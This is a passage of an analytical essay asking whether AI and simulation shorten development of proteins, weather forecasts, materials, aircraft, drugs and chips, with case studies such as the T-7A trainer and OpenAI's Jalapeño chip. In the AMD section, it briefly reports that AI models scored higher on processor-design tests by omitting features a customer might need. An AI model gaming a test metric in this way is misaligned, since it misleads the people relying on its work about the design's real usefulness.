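All three had happened by the end of 2023. The arithmetic is correct, but each forecast depends on choices that deserve a closer look.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, research teams have competed every two years, in an event called CASP, to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, came close to laboratory accuracy in 2020. Generous and colleagues do not give the target score they used, but a date in the 2070s implies about 76% to 84%. The same line reaches 90% in 2087.

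The projected date also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If accuracy had kept growing by the same percentage each year, instead of by the same number of points, it would have reached 80% in about 2040. Neither assumption is obviously right for a score that cannot exceed 100%.

The starting point is also questionable. CASP's usual score averages the percentage of a protein's building blocks that a model places within each of four distances of their true positions. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains that a score of around 20 means a largely random model. If the Los Alamos percentages are on this scale, the 1994 score was no better than chance, and a straight line drawn from it is weak evidence of how hard the rest of the problem was. The paper also reports that gains in the 1998 to 2002 contests came mainly on proteins of intermediate difficulty, so judging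 the old methods on the most complex proteins makes them look especially slow.

A different measure would have given some warning. Before researchers could predict whole shapes, they tried to predict contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that are far apart on the chain but close together once it folds. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the precision of the best method, counting only its most confident predictions, rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, when teams began using deep neural networks. Someone who followed this measure would have known by 2018 that the old pace had ended, but could not have used it to predict when AlphaFold's breakthrough would come. Extended in a straight line, the trend reached 100% in 2020. The actual figure that year was 75.1%, almost unchanged, although predictions of whole shapes improved greatly.

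An analyst in 2015 did not have this warning. Choosing a better curve and measure reduces the error from half a century to perhaps twenty years, but no reasonable extrapolation of the old trend gives 2020.

FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather, achieved the 45,000-fold speed-up. Getting the same gain from faster computers alone would take 15.5 doublings, which would be complete in 2045 if each takes 18 months, or in 2053 if each takes two years. Generous and colleagues think 18 months is probably too optimistic, because physical simulations make poor use of machines with huge numbers of processors. However, a forecast based only on hardware leaves out the improvements programmers make to simulations by finding better methods.

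The comparison is also between different kinds of work. FourCastNet is a surrogate model, a fast learned model that imitates a slower physical simulation. It learned from decades of past weather that meteorologists had reconstructed by combining observations with a physical simulation, so both had to exist before it could be built.

For a new kind of machine, there may be no such archive, and engineers have to pay for the slow runs themselves. Suppose a surrogate needs 500 slow simulations as training material and then runs 45,000 times faster. Ignoring the time spent on training:

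- An engineer who wants to examine 1,000 designs finishes about twice as fast as before.
- One who wants to examine a million designs finishes about 1,900 times as fast.

So the surrogate helps most with searches so large that nobody would have attempted them before, and much less with an ordinary design job. But it does run much faster, and an analyst who assumed that fast simulation had to wait for fast hardware would have been wrong by two decades about when forecasters could run thousands of quick forecasts.

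**Materials.** The third advance came from GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, which predicts which crystals would be stable. At the old rate of 2,500 discoveries a year, reaching 400,000 would take 160 years. This assumes the rate never rises, which is strange for a field whose computers kept improving. If the rate had grown by 5% a year, it would have taken 45 years.

More importantly, the 400,000 are predictions that certain arrangements of atoms would not break down into other compounds, and nobody has made most of them. To be useful, a material must not only be stable but also be affordable to produce and do something that existing materials cannot. If laboratories could make and test 2,500 of the crystals a year, testing them all would take 160 years, the same figure as before.

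A chemist looking for a better battery material doesn't need to test them all. Starting with the most promising candidates may save years of searching. How much time it saves depends on how often the predictions are right and how long it takes to make and test a sample, and we can't learn either from the number of predictions. Of the three examples, this is the weakest evidence that a technology will arrive sooner.

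### How much do the examples prove?

Generous and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so the cases, like the AI Impacts list of sudden jumps, cannot serve as a base rate. A fair test would start with a list of forecasts drawn up in 2015 and count how many AI has since overtaken. Generous and colleagues also argue for a large national investment in AI for defence, which gave them a reason to pick dramatic examples.

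The examples show that a pace sustained for decades need not reflect something deep about the problem, though people often defend extrapolation by assuming that it does. By 2016, protein prediction had made slow, well-measured progress for over twenty years, but that record was almost useless for predicting the next five. The same was true of mathematical conjectures in 2026. In each case the work was computation or reasoning, people could check the results, and researchers already had a large store of data or earlier proofs to build on.

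The Los Alamos authors write that AI is upsetting timescales "unevenly". They fear that an adversary's science will speed up while American shipyards and weapons plants carry on at the old pace. Construction of the first submarine in the American Columbia class formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade.

A forecaster who accepts all of this has good reason to allow less time for a calculation, but a much weaker reason to do so for a submarine.

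### Was a piece missing?

A technology may have stood still because it needed something that did not exist yet, rather than because research was slow. Once the missing piece arrives, progress can be quick, so the long wait is a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take.

Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, proposes that an invention must first be technically possible and have a market at a price people will pay. A working demonstration is not enough, since early threshing machines broke down too often and early light bulbs burned out too quickly. It makes sense to ask why nobody has succeeded only once both conditions hold, and even then inventors need time to get the idea, find money and discard failures. Crawford used to wonder why navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the need was obvious. The reason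 seems to be that sailors could not read flags at a distance until ships carried telescopes.

Crawford cannot readily think of a gap that the model fails to explain, but a model that includes technology, markets, funding, communication and social attitudes can explain almost any delay after the fact. The model would be more convincing if someone used it to identify the missing factor in advance.

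In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, used Claude to examine whether each of 166 inventions could have been made earlier. Most could not have appeared much sooner, according to *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a post about the study on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The aeroplane needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines existed from about 1880, so the earliest realistic date for powered flight was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

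The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were exceptions that came long after they were possible, and the Jacquard loom and canned food were also quite late. Potter found that the gap between possibility and invention shrank after 1900, and that the missing prerequisite was more often a technology than a scientific discovery.

The aeroplane shows how a record of failure can mislead. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799. An observer in 1890 who applied Sevilla and Erdil's rule to the 91 years without powered flight would have given it a one-in-eight chance of arriving by 1903. Someone who had tracked the weight of engines instead would have known that nobody had a suitable engine for most of those 91 years, so the lack of flight in that time was no evidence about the 1890s.

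The findings depend on Claude's estimates of when each invention became possible, which are hard to verify. A language model learns from histories written by people who knew the outcome, and such histories tend to make each step seem to follow naturally from the last. The dates are also imprecise. If the estimate for the aeroplane is off by ten years either way, its gap could be anywhere from about five to 25 years. Potter published the prompt and full answer for every invention, so historians can at least check them one by one.

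Like the products that Gross and colleagues studied, the inventions in the sample are all successes, and a better model would not fix that. The sample leaves out any device that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet. An invention that became possible in 1950 also cannot yet have a gap of a century, as one that became possible in 1700 can. If the inventions are sorted by when they became possible, some of the narrowing in the gap would appear even if people had not become any quicker.

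### What can AI supply?

If Potter's findings are roughly right, they support the case against extrapolation in one respect, because a technology that has been stuck for fifty years may advance suddenly when the last obstacle is removed. But they also suggest that modern inventors miss few opportunities. If people usually make an invention soon after it becomes possible, an AI system that searches for overlooked inventions will not find many. It would have to make the prerequisites available sooner, and most of those are technologies that somebody has to build.

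AI is well suited to supplying some missing pieces. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans of how discoveries depend on who knows whom. When the researchers who understood the separate ideas behind an important new material were several acquaintances apart, the discovery came more than 50% more slowly on average, and in some cases more than a decade later. A model trained on both literatures does not depend on those researchers meeting. AI is also well suited to calculations that were once too slow to run, as protein folding showed.

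Better reasoning alone can't supply other missing pieces. AI can help an engineer design a stronger magnet or a purer material, but a factory still has to make it and someone has to test whether it lasts. If the missing piece is a market, as it was for some early inventions, designing the product faster doesn't create demand for it. Several pieces may also be missing at once, in which case supplying one produces no progress that an outsider could see.

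A forecaster who expects a long stall to end suddenly should be able to name what is missing and explain how AI would provide it. In 1850, for example, powered flight needed a lighter engine, and new wing designs alone would have done little to bring it closer. Even with a good design for such an engine, somebody would still have had to build it, run it until it broke and then build a better one.

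## Did computers and simulation shorten the development of physical products?

Engineers were trying to avoid repeatedly building and breaking prototypes long before today's AI. Since the 1970s they have moved more and more of this testing onto computers, expecting cheap simulations to replace slow physical tests. Many of the projects that did so have now finished or are years late, so their schedules can show whether simulation shortened development.

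### How does a simulation replace a physical trial?

Engineers designing an aircraft wing used to build a scale model of each candidate design, put it in a wind tunnel and measure the forces on it. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing air or liquid, lets them do most of the choosing between designs before they build any models.

1. **Model the physics.** A program divides the air around the wing into millions of small cells and applies the laws of motion to each, adjusting the flow until neighbouring cells agree.
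2. **Calibrate against tests.** No computer can follow every small swirl of air around a whole aircraft, so programmers replace the smallest ones with approximate formulas. They tune these to measurements and check the predictions against wings whose behaviour they already know.
3. **Search on the computer.** Engineers vary the wing's sweep, thickness and twist, and discard the versions that perform badly.
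4. **Build only the best.** The few survivors go into the tunnel.

Wind-tunnel tests can be misleading too, because air flows differently around a small model than around a full-sized aircraft. Engineers usually measure this difference with the Reynolds number, which depends on size, speed and the properties of the air. When Boeing tested models of its 777 airliner at a NASA site, the number reached at most 16 million, compared with 40 to 50 million in cruising flight, so engineers had to extrapolate. Engineers trust a simulation most when the new wing resembles older ones that have been tested and flown.

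A detailed simulation can take hours or days for each design. Surrogate models, such as the weather program FourCastNet, speed up the search for a good design. To train one, engineers choose a range for each design variable and run the slow simulation on perhaps a few hundred combinations spread across those ranges. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs closely match the simulated results. The engineers hold back some runs from training and use them to test the network on new designs.

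The surrogate network is fast because it calculates lift and drag directly from the wing's shape with one fixed set of multiplications, whereas the simulation has to adjust millions of cells repeatedly until the flow settles.

For the same reason, a surrogate can fail badly outside its training data. A wing's lift grows roughly in proportion to its angle to the oncoming air until, at around 15 degrees, the flow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing stalls. If the training runs cover only 0 to 10 degrees, a surrogate that learns the straight line perfectly and extends it will predict twice as much lift at 20 degrees as at 10, when a real wing would have stalled. Testing the surrogate on the runs that engineers kept back would not reveal the error, because those runs come from the same range.

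An automated search makes this worse. It picks the designs with the best predicted performance, and some of them score well only because the surrogate's predictions are wrong. Careful engineers therefore rerun the slow simulation on the chosen designs and add the results to the training data.

### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Boeing tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for its 767, which entered service in 1982. At the start of testing for the 7E7, later renamed the 787, Boeing (2003) expected to need no more than a dozen, because engineers could screen out weak designs on the computer. That forecast implied at least a fourfold reduction.

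The testing period did not shrink as clearly. The first round of high-speed tests covered only four wings, but Boeing (2003) planned further rounds through 2006. The second round, in 2004, used wind tunnels at four sites (Boeing, 2004). A decade later, engineers on the 777X, a new version of the 777, used wind tunnel tests partly to check their simulations, according to Aerocontact's *Boeing begins 777X high-speed wind tunnel tests*.

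The original 777, which came between the 767 and the 787, was the first airliner that Boeing designed entirely with three-dimensional computer models. Engineers could check on a screen whether a pipe ran through a floor beam, and they didn't build the usual full-scale mock-up. If these tools had shortened whole programmes, the time from launch to first service should have fallen.

| Airliner | Launch | First service | Time taken |
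|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | July 1978 | September 1982 | 4 years 2 months |
| 777 | October 1990 | June 1995 | 4 years 8 months |
| 787 | April 2004 | October 2011 | 7 years 6 months |

Boeing planned to put the 787 into service in May 2008, after about four years of development, roughly as long as the 767 had taken. It entered service nearly three and a half years late, mainly because of problems with production and structure rather than the choice of wing shape. Boeing had switched to carbon-fibre composites for most of the structure and asked suppliers around the world to deliver large finished sections. Many of the first sections arrived incomplete, and fasteners ran short. In 2009 a ground test showed higher stresses where the wing joins the body than the computer models had predicted, and engineers had to reinforce the join.

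Three airliners are too few for statistics, and the 787 was more ambitious than the 767. Boeing designed the 787 to burn about 20% less fuel than the aircraft it would replace. Better tools probably helped make that possible, and without them a comparable aircraft might have taken even longer. But a forecast made in 2004 by subtracting the time saved in the wind tunnel from the 767's schedule would have put the 787's entry into service much too early.

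The 777X has taken longer still, even though it is based on an existing design. Boeing launched it in 2013 for delivery in 2020, and in October 2025 postponed the first delivery to 2027. Part of the delay came from certification, the process by which regulators approve an aircraft. American regulators became much stricter after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Manufacturers can use simulations to support their case for approval, but regulators decide how much physical evidence is enough.

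### The T-7A: from screen to sky in three years

The T-7A Red Hawk is a more direct test because Boeing and the US Air Force presented it as a showcase for digital engineering. In digital engineering, a product is designed, built and tested around shared computer models. Boeing is developing the jet with Sweden's Saab to train fighter pilots and replace the T-38, which is more than 60 years old.

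*Computer screen to first flight in three years* (Jackson, 2020), written for Boeing, reports that the T-7 aircraft went from computer design to first flight in 36 months. It also reports that the software took half as long to develop and that assembly took 80% fewer hours. Jackson expected the first deliveries in 2023 and initial operational capability, when the Air Force can begin using the aircraft for its purpose, in 2024. In Defense News' *The T-7 takes shape* (2021), a Boeing manager said that flow simulation alone gave designers aerodynamic data seven to nine months sooner than wind tunnel models would have.

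These were the company's own figures, but some have a plausible explanation. Suppliers drilled the holes in each part so precisely that workers no longer had to drill tens of thousands of holes during assembly. Boeing repeated the 80% figure to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) also describes how the schedule changed.

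| Milestone | 2010 estimate | 2018 plan | 2023 plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development begins | November 2012 | September 2018 | | Began September 2018 |
| Decision to start limited production | September 2016 | December 2023 | February 2025 | Taken April 2026 |
| Initial operational capability | July 2017 | March 2026 | January 2027 | Expected 2027 |
| Decision on full production | September 2017 | September 2025 | January 2027 | Expected fiscal 2029 |

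The production approval and the 2027 target come from *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (Military Times, 2026). The last date comes from *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, a review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Air Force was still awaiting the jet's formal entry into service, which could come as soon as the following year.

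Nearly six years of the decade-long delay that critics often cite came before the aircraft's development began, largely because of Air Force decisions about funding and priorities. The period after the contract is therefore a better test of digital design. The 2018 plan allowed 63 months from the contract to the first production decision, but it took 91, 44% longer than planned.

### What held it up?

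The hardest problem was getting the pilot out safely in an emergency. An explosive cord shatters the canopy, and small rockets fire the seat through the hole. Early tests suggested that the blast would cause a concussion in more than 20% of ejections, when the limit was 5%. The test dummies also showed risks to the spine, eyes and neck.

Boeing and Air Force officials told GAO that there was little test data on how a blast in a space as small as a cockpit injures the brain, and few methods for assessing such injuries. With so little data, engineers could not calibrate a model, so they had to fire a cockpit along rails, launch the dummies and examine the results. After one such test, more than 15 months passed before the next, in February 2023, partly because Boeing and the Air Force disagreed about how to apply the injury standard.

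The flight-control software also took longer than Boeing expected. When the jet flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, especially at low speed, unexpected airflow made the wings move. A programme engineer told GAO that this behaviour is hard to predict with either a wind tunnel or a computer model. Air Force specialists expected Boeing to need another five or six versions of the software, each taking about six months.

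Some delays had more ordinary causes. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew only 42% of its 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. It had two prototypes and kept one flying by taking parts from the other. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) attributed further delays to extra engineering analysis, slow software, and too few maintenance staff and spare parts. The Air Force now expects to finish most development testing in April 2028 and the rest in May 2029.

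The Air Force approved production before then, accepting concurrency, or starting a later stage of a project before an earlier one is finished. Rodney Stevens, the Air Force official in charge, said waiting for all the tests would have delayed the jet even more, according to NTSA, a training and simulation industry association. To limit the risk, officials will approve each of the first three batches separately. If later tests reveal a fault, the Air Force may still have to modify aircraft it has already bought.

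The customer didn't always receive the information that a digital programme was supposed to share freely, and faster software doesn't settle disputes over who is entitled to it. By January 2023 Boeing had supplied only about a third of the full parts list, which was more than three years overdue, and had blacked out some of the details. In March 2026 an internal Air Force presentation rated the job of keeping the aircraft flying as high risk, according to Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* (2026).

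### How much did digital engineering save?

The 36-month figure is accurate, but it applies to two early prototypes that differ from the aircraft the Air Force is buying. DOT&E considers them so different from the five later test aircraft that it will not use the prototypes' flight data in its final evaluation. Boeing built the prototypes as demonstrators before it won the contract, and most of the work of qualifying a military trainer remained after the first flight in late 2016.

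If design began three years before that flight and the jet enters service in mid-2027, the whole project will have taken about 13 and a half years. Getting aerodynamic data eight months sooner would have shortened it by about 5%, assuming nothing else was holding it up at the time.

Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called digital design "over-hyped" in May 2023. Kendall thought it was far more efficient than moving documents around, but said it could not replace testing and did not help with a design unlike anything engineers had made before.

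Supporters can reply that the T-7A was never fully digital. GAO looks for a digital twin, a virtual copy that updates automatically with data from the real product, and a digital thread, which gives engineers and users access to the same current data throughout the product's life. The T-7A programme has a digital model but neither a twin nor a thread, although Boeing said in 2020 that the jet was built along a digital thread. Of the 48 weapon programmes that GAO examined for these practices, only four were developing or planning a full digital twin, and only seven a digital thread.

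So the complete version of the idea has had little testing. GAO thinks it could have reduced the risks of building T-7A aircraft before the tests were finished, but a twin probably wouldn't have supplied the missing injury data before the sled tests, or the missing mechanics and spare parts.

### Where does the saved time go?

Some of the time saved on individual steps doesn't shorten the project, because the finish date depends on other steps. Suppose the aerodynamic work on a new jet takes 24 months and the ejection seat takes 60, and two teams do them side by side. Cutting the aerodynamic work to 16 months doesn't change the finish date. Project managers call the chain of steps that determines the finish date the critical path. A forecaster has to ask whether a tool speeds up a step on that path and, if so, whether another step then becomes the bottleneck.

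Engineers also use better tools to attempt more complicated products, and the extra parts have to work together. Doubling the number of subsystems from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones do. The Air Force's T-7A trainer is meant to link aircraft in flight with simulators on the ground so that students in both can train together, which earlier Air Force trainers could not do. GAO reported that the first test of the whole linked system would come in July 2027, nearly three years later than planned.

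Engineers may also be tempted to use a faster search to find a better design rather than to finish sooner. If each simulation becomes ten times faster, they can complete the same search in a tenth of the time or examine ten times as many designs in the same time. The second option gives customers a better product but doesn't shorten development. In aviation, the better design is often worth the wait because airlines keep an aircraft for decades and pay for its fuel throughout.

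American weapons programmes in general show little sign of having sped up. According to GAO, the average time to deliver a major system has risen to more than 12 years, even as digital tools have spread. Measured the same way, the T-7A's roughly nine years from contract to service would be shorter than average. But this is weak evidence about the effect of digital design, because a trainer is much simpler than a nuclear submarine and the T-7A's prototypes had flown before the contract. Any time that computers saved was not enough to bring the average down. The rise does not show that they slowed projects, since the average also reflects changing budgets, immature technologies and optimistic planning.

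### Eroom's law: cheaper tools, dearer drugs

Drug development gives a longer record and a starker contrast. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They named the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

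Over the same period, the tools of drug research improved greatly. The cost of sequencing DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing. Machines made it possible to screen huge numbers of chemicals against a biological target, and chemists began to design molecules on computers. Scannell's later essay, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, notes that some of these inputs became orders of magnitude cheaper between 1950 and 2010, while the number of drugs approved per dollar fell roughly a hundredfold.

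Eroom's law measures drugs per dollar, not drugs per year. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 because companies kept spending more. Someone in 1980 could have predicted the next thirty years of approvals quite well by extending the yearly number. They would have been wrong if they had instead expected cheaper screening to produce many more medicines, even with a perfect forecast of screening costs.

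Exponential trends in efficiency, like trends in price, cannot safely be extended forever. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* jokingly extends Eroom's law to 2329, when developing one drug would cost more than the world's economic output.

The decline probably has several causes. Yao (2021), in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, lists three of the biggest from the original paper: new drugs have to improve on older ones, regulators demand more evidence, and researchers have shifted towards screening chemicals against single molecular targets even though they understand many diseases poorly.

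In the later essay, Scannell mainly emphasises competition from older drugs. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the same medicine, often at about a tenth of the price. These unpatented copies have grown from around a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. A company with a new antidepressant must compete with cheap drugs that already work, so research money moves to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where there is less competition because past methods failed.

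Those are also the diseases for which laboratory tests are worst at predicting what will happen in patients. Scannell argues that this matters more than the number of chemicals a company can test. Suppose a company screens 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10 would work in people:

- A poor test passes half of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. The company takes 104 drugs into human trials and 5 of them work, a success rate of about 5%.
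- A better test also passes half of the good ones but only 1% of the bad. The company takes about 15 into trials and 5 work, a success rate of about 34%.

If the company keeps the poor test and screens a hundred times as many candidates, it finds a hundred times as many good drugs, but they are hidden among more than 10,000 candidates that need human trials. Choosing only the highest scorers from this larger pool helps little if a high score barely predicts whether a drug will work in patients.

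The same problem limits pattern-recognition software, including AI. It performs poorly without enough training data that closely resemble the real task, and a laboratory test that cannot tell good drugs from bad ones will not produce such data. The surrogate model of the wing has a similar limitation, but engineers can check its best designs with a slower, accurate simulation, which biologists often cannot do.

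The downward trend ended around 2010. Since then, approvals have roughly doubled and drugs per dollar have risen modestly, though by far less than they had fallen. Scannell attributes much of the recovery to genetics, which helps researchers match a drug to the patients whose disease it could treat. This approach has worked best for rare diseases caused by a single faulty gene, where laboratory tests predict the results in people relatively well. The gain is therefore smaller than it looks, because each new drug now has fewer eligible patients on average.

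Cheap sequencing eventually helped, but decades after the first methods for reading DNA appeared in the 1970s, and mostly where it made researchers better at matching drugs to patients. A forecast based on its falling price would have missed both the delay and the kind of disease it helped to treat.

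## How much faster does AI make chip and circuit-board design?

Chip design should be easier to speed up than aircraft or drug development. Until the design goes to a factory, the whole product exists as computer files, and engineers can test most of its behaviour by simulation. Chip companies have also reported some of the largest time savings from AI so far.

### From specification to silicon

Most of the work that AI can speed up comes before tape-out, the point at which designers send a finished chip design to be manufactured.

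| Stage | What happens | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip must do, how fast and with how much power | Helps to divide the chip into modules, while people make the main decisions |
| Hardware description code | Engineers write code, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves through the circuit at each tick of the clock | Writes and rewrites the code |
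| Verification | Engineers simulate the design, compare it with a reference and look for bugs | Writes tests, reads the logs and proposes fixes |
| Layout | Software turns the code into logic gates, places them and connects them | Searches for arrangements that need less space, power or time |
| Tape-out | Engineers run final checks and send the files to a factory | Very little, because standard software does the checks |
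| Manufacture | A factory builds up the circuits on silicon wafers, then cuts and packages the chips | Helps to find the causes of defects |
| Testing | Engineers switch on the first chips, look for faults and write software for them | Writes and tunes the software |

Chip designers were using AI before today's language models. Synopsys, a leading maker of electronic design automation (EDA) software, launched a tool in 2020 that learns from earlier attempts how to improve a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. Engineers still chose what to try next. Newer AI agents can change a design, run several tools, read the results and try again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

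Mistakes cost far more in chips than in software, because an update can't repair a faulty circuit. For the most advanced chips, one set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, costs more than $30 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Engineers therefore test a design exhaustively before sending it to be manufactured. The same team's earlier paper, *Design Conductor* (2026), reports that this testing, called verification, often takes more than half of total spending. If it takes a similar share of the time, a tool that speeds up everything else cannot double the pace.

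AI learned to write hardware code before it learned other parts of chip design. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026), a review, finds that leading systems pass more than 95% of standard tests that ask for small pieces of hardware code. On tasks closer to production, such as building the test environment for a design, the pass rate ranges from about 3% to 34%. Newer models may well do better. Another survey, *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), argues that the central difficulty is keeping the specification, code and tests consistent with one another, which a model can fail to do even if it performs each task well separately.

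### Jalapeño: nine months to tape-out

The best-documented fast project is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is built for inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests). OpenAI did the core design with help from the chip company Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). When the companies unveiled the chip in June, OpenAI (2026) said they had taken it from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for a high-performance custom chip.

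Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, puts the old norm at 18 to 24 months in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. That makes the work from the first RTL code to tape-out 2 to 2.7 times faster, though the whole project took longer. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives several of the missing dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
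| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Early 2025 | Engineers start using AI models on the design |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | The first chips start running |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom unveil the chip |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip in data centres |
| 2027 | Production rises gradually, with most chips due late in the year |

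Ho told Tom's Hardware that "that work" began in November 2025, but a nine-month design started then would have reached tape-out in August 2026, two months after OpenAI showed working samples. A start in about February 2025 fits the other evidence.

The project spans about 41 months, from the first hiring to the end of 2027. If the design had taken 18 to 24 months and everything else had stayed the same, the project would have taken 50 to 56 months. By the speed-up formula, more than halving the design time made the whole project only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

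Ho has described how AI agents saved time by working overnight. Engineers set hundreds of them to work on verification, timing and circuit area, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. The agents read the logs, worked out what had gone wrong and adjusted the settings for the next run. Without them, a run that failed at midnight might have waited until morning for an engineer. The team used the standard EDA tools for the final checks before tape-out because Ho saw no real alternative.

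AI also made some circuits smaller. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that changes proposed by its models had cut the area of logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which handles many calculations in parallel, and 10% in the matrix unit. At the Hot Chips conference in August it had given 8% and 10%. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, and all these figures apply to parts of the chip rather than the whole. Smaller circuits improve the chip but don't mean it is finished sooner, although OpenAI says the savings let it add computing power without delaying the schedule.

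The first version also left a lot of room for improvement. The revised chip, B0, should deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the original, A0. Tom's Hardware considers this closer to the gain from a new generation than from a normal revision, and suspects that the new team overlooked something in the first design. B0 also makes it much easier for engineers to trace what happens inside the chip. If OpenAI mass-produces B0, the nine months yielded only a working draft. That could still be a sensible way to develop a chip, since engineers learn things from real silicon that they can't learn from a simulation.

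### How much of the credit belongs to AI?

Ho attributes the speed to a small group of very good engineers using AI, and says OpenAI "didn't replace" its engineers. He also says the team made pragmatic choices, such as not stacking circuits in three dimensions or building optical connections into the package. A more ambitious chip might have taken longer with the same tools.

Broadcom's contribution is hard to separate from AI's. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of logic between its customers' chips, which shortens design with or without AI. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging methods such chips need. It expects the schedule to be closer to normal for a company that lacks such a partner, OpenAI's private AI tools or OpenAI's knowledge of its own workloads. Futurum does business with many technology companies, but its point is reasonable.

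OpenAI's engineers started the project with o3-mini, which is very weak by current standards, and Ho says AI models improved enormously before tape-out. So either AI deserves less of the credit than the headlines suggest, or a team starting now could save much more time. OpenAI's second chip should provide some evidence, but the comparison will be imperfect. Ho won't promise another nine-month design and doubts that OpenAI will release chips at that rate, because replacing a fleet of chips for a 2% improvement isn't worth the trouble.

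The size of the speed-up also depends on the usual development time used for comparison. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, such a chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out. Dividing that by nine months gives a speed-up of 2.7 to 4 times, but the two periods start at different points. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which reduces the speed-up to between 1.5 and 2.3 times.

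### A year of progress in five months

OpenAI's work with the chipmaker AMD avoids one of these problems, because the models had to improve circuits that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area on AMD's flagship graphics processor. It describes this as roughly a year of progress in under five months, a speed-up of at least 2.4 times. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture, and verified smaller gains on its next main processor.

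The result is more impressive than a benchmark score because these are production chips. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* makes clear that the figures come from OpenAI, which doesn't explain how it calculated a normal year's progress. "Up to 14%" is also the best result, not the average. AMD received better circuits, but neither company has said that the finished processor will go on sale sooner.

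This kind of optimisation suits AI because software can check each rewritten circuit automatically, but a higher score may not mean a more useful design. In OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processors, every model scored better when it designed a processor from written requirements than when it tried to improve the existing one. OpenAI notes that starting from scratch let the models omit features, such as performance counters, that did little for speed on the test programs. A customer might have needed those features. OpenAI suggests that future tests require them, limit area more tightly and check timing after layout.

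### Weeks, days and hours

Teams on smaller projects report much faster work, though usually on less of the design process. The most striking example is Redwood, an AI chip design from the startup Architect Labs. *Redwood* (2026) reports that two human architects wrote a specification, and the company's AI system then produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software in under two weeks. The system could also check a changed specification and have it running on hardware within 48 hours.

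That hardware is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip that engineers can reconfigure by loading a file. Architect Labs has not yet sent a custom version for manufacture, so the two weeks exclude final layout, manufacture and testing of the finished chip. An error on an FPGA costs little to correct, whereas an error in a custom chip may require new manufacturing masks.

Architect Labs' claim that Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, is a projection, according to Buntz (2026) in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*. The Russian article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* ("AI designed a chip for AI by itself") reports that, in measurements on one small language model, Redwood running on an FPGA produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of words) per second and the Jetson produced 28.

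The custom chip is projected to produce 49. The FPGA ran at 250 megahertz and the Jetson at 1,020, and multiplying 12.1 by the ratio of those speeds gives 49. So the projection apparently assumes that custom Redwood will match the Jetson's clock speed and that nothing else will limit its output. The company still has to show this by completing the layout and making the chip.

Verkor, another startup, has gone further into layout. Its agent turned a 219-word document into the layout file for a simple processor in 12 hours. Krishna and his colleagues compare the processor's performance to that of a budget Intel processor from 2011. They used manufacturing rules meant for research, which no factory offers, so nobody could have made the chip from that file. Their newer system designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours, but it too produced a layout, for an FPGA, rather than a manufactured chip.

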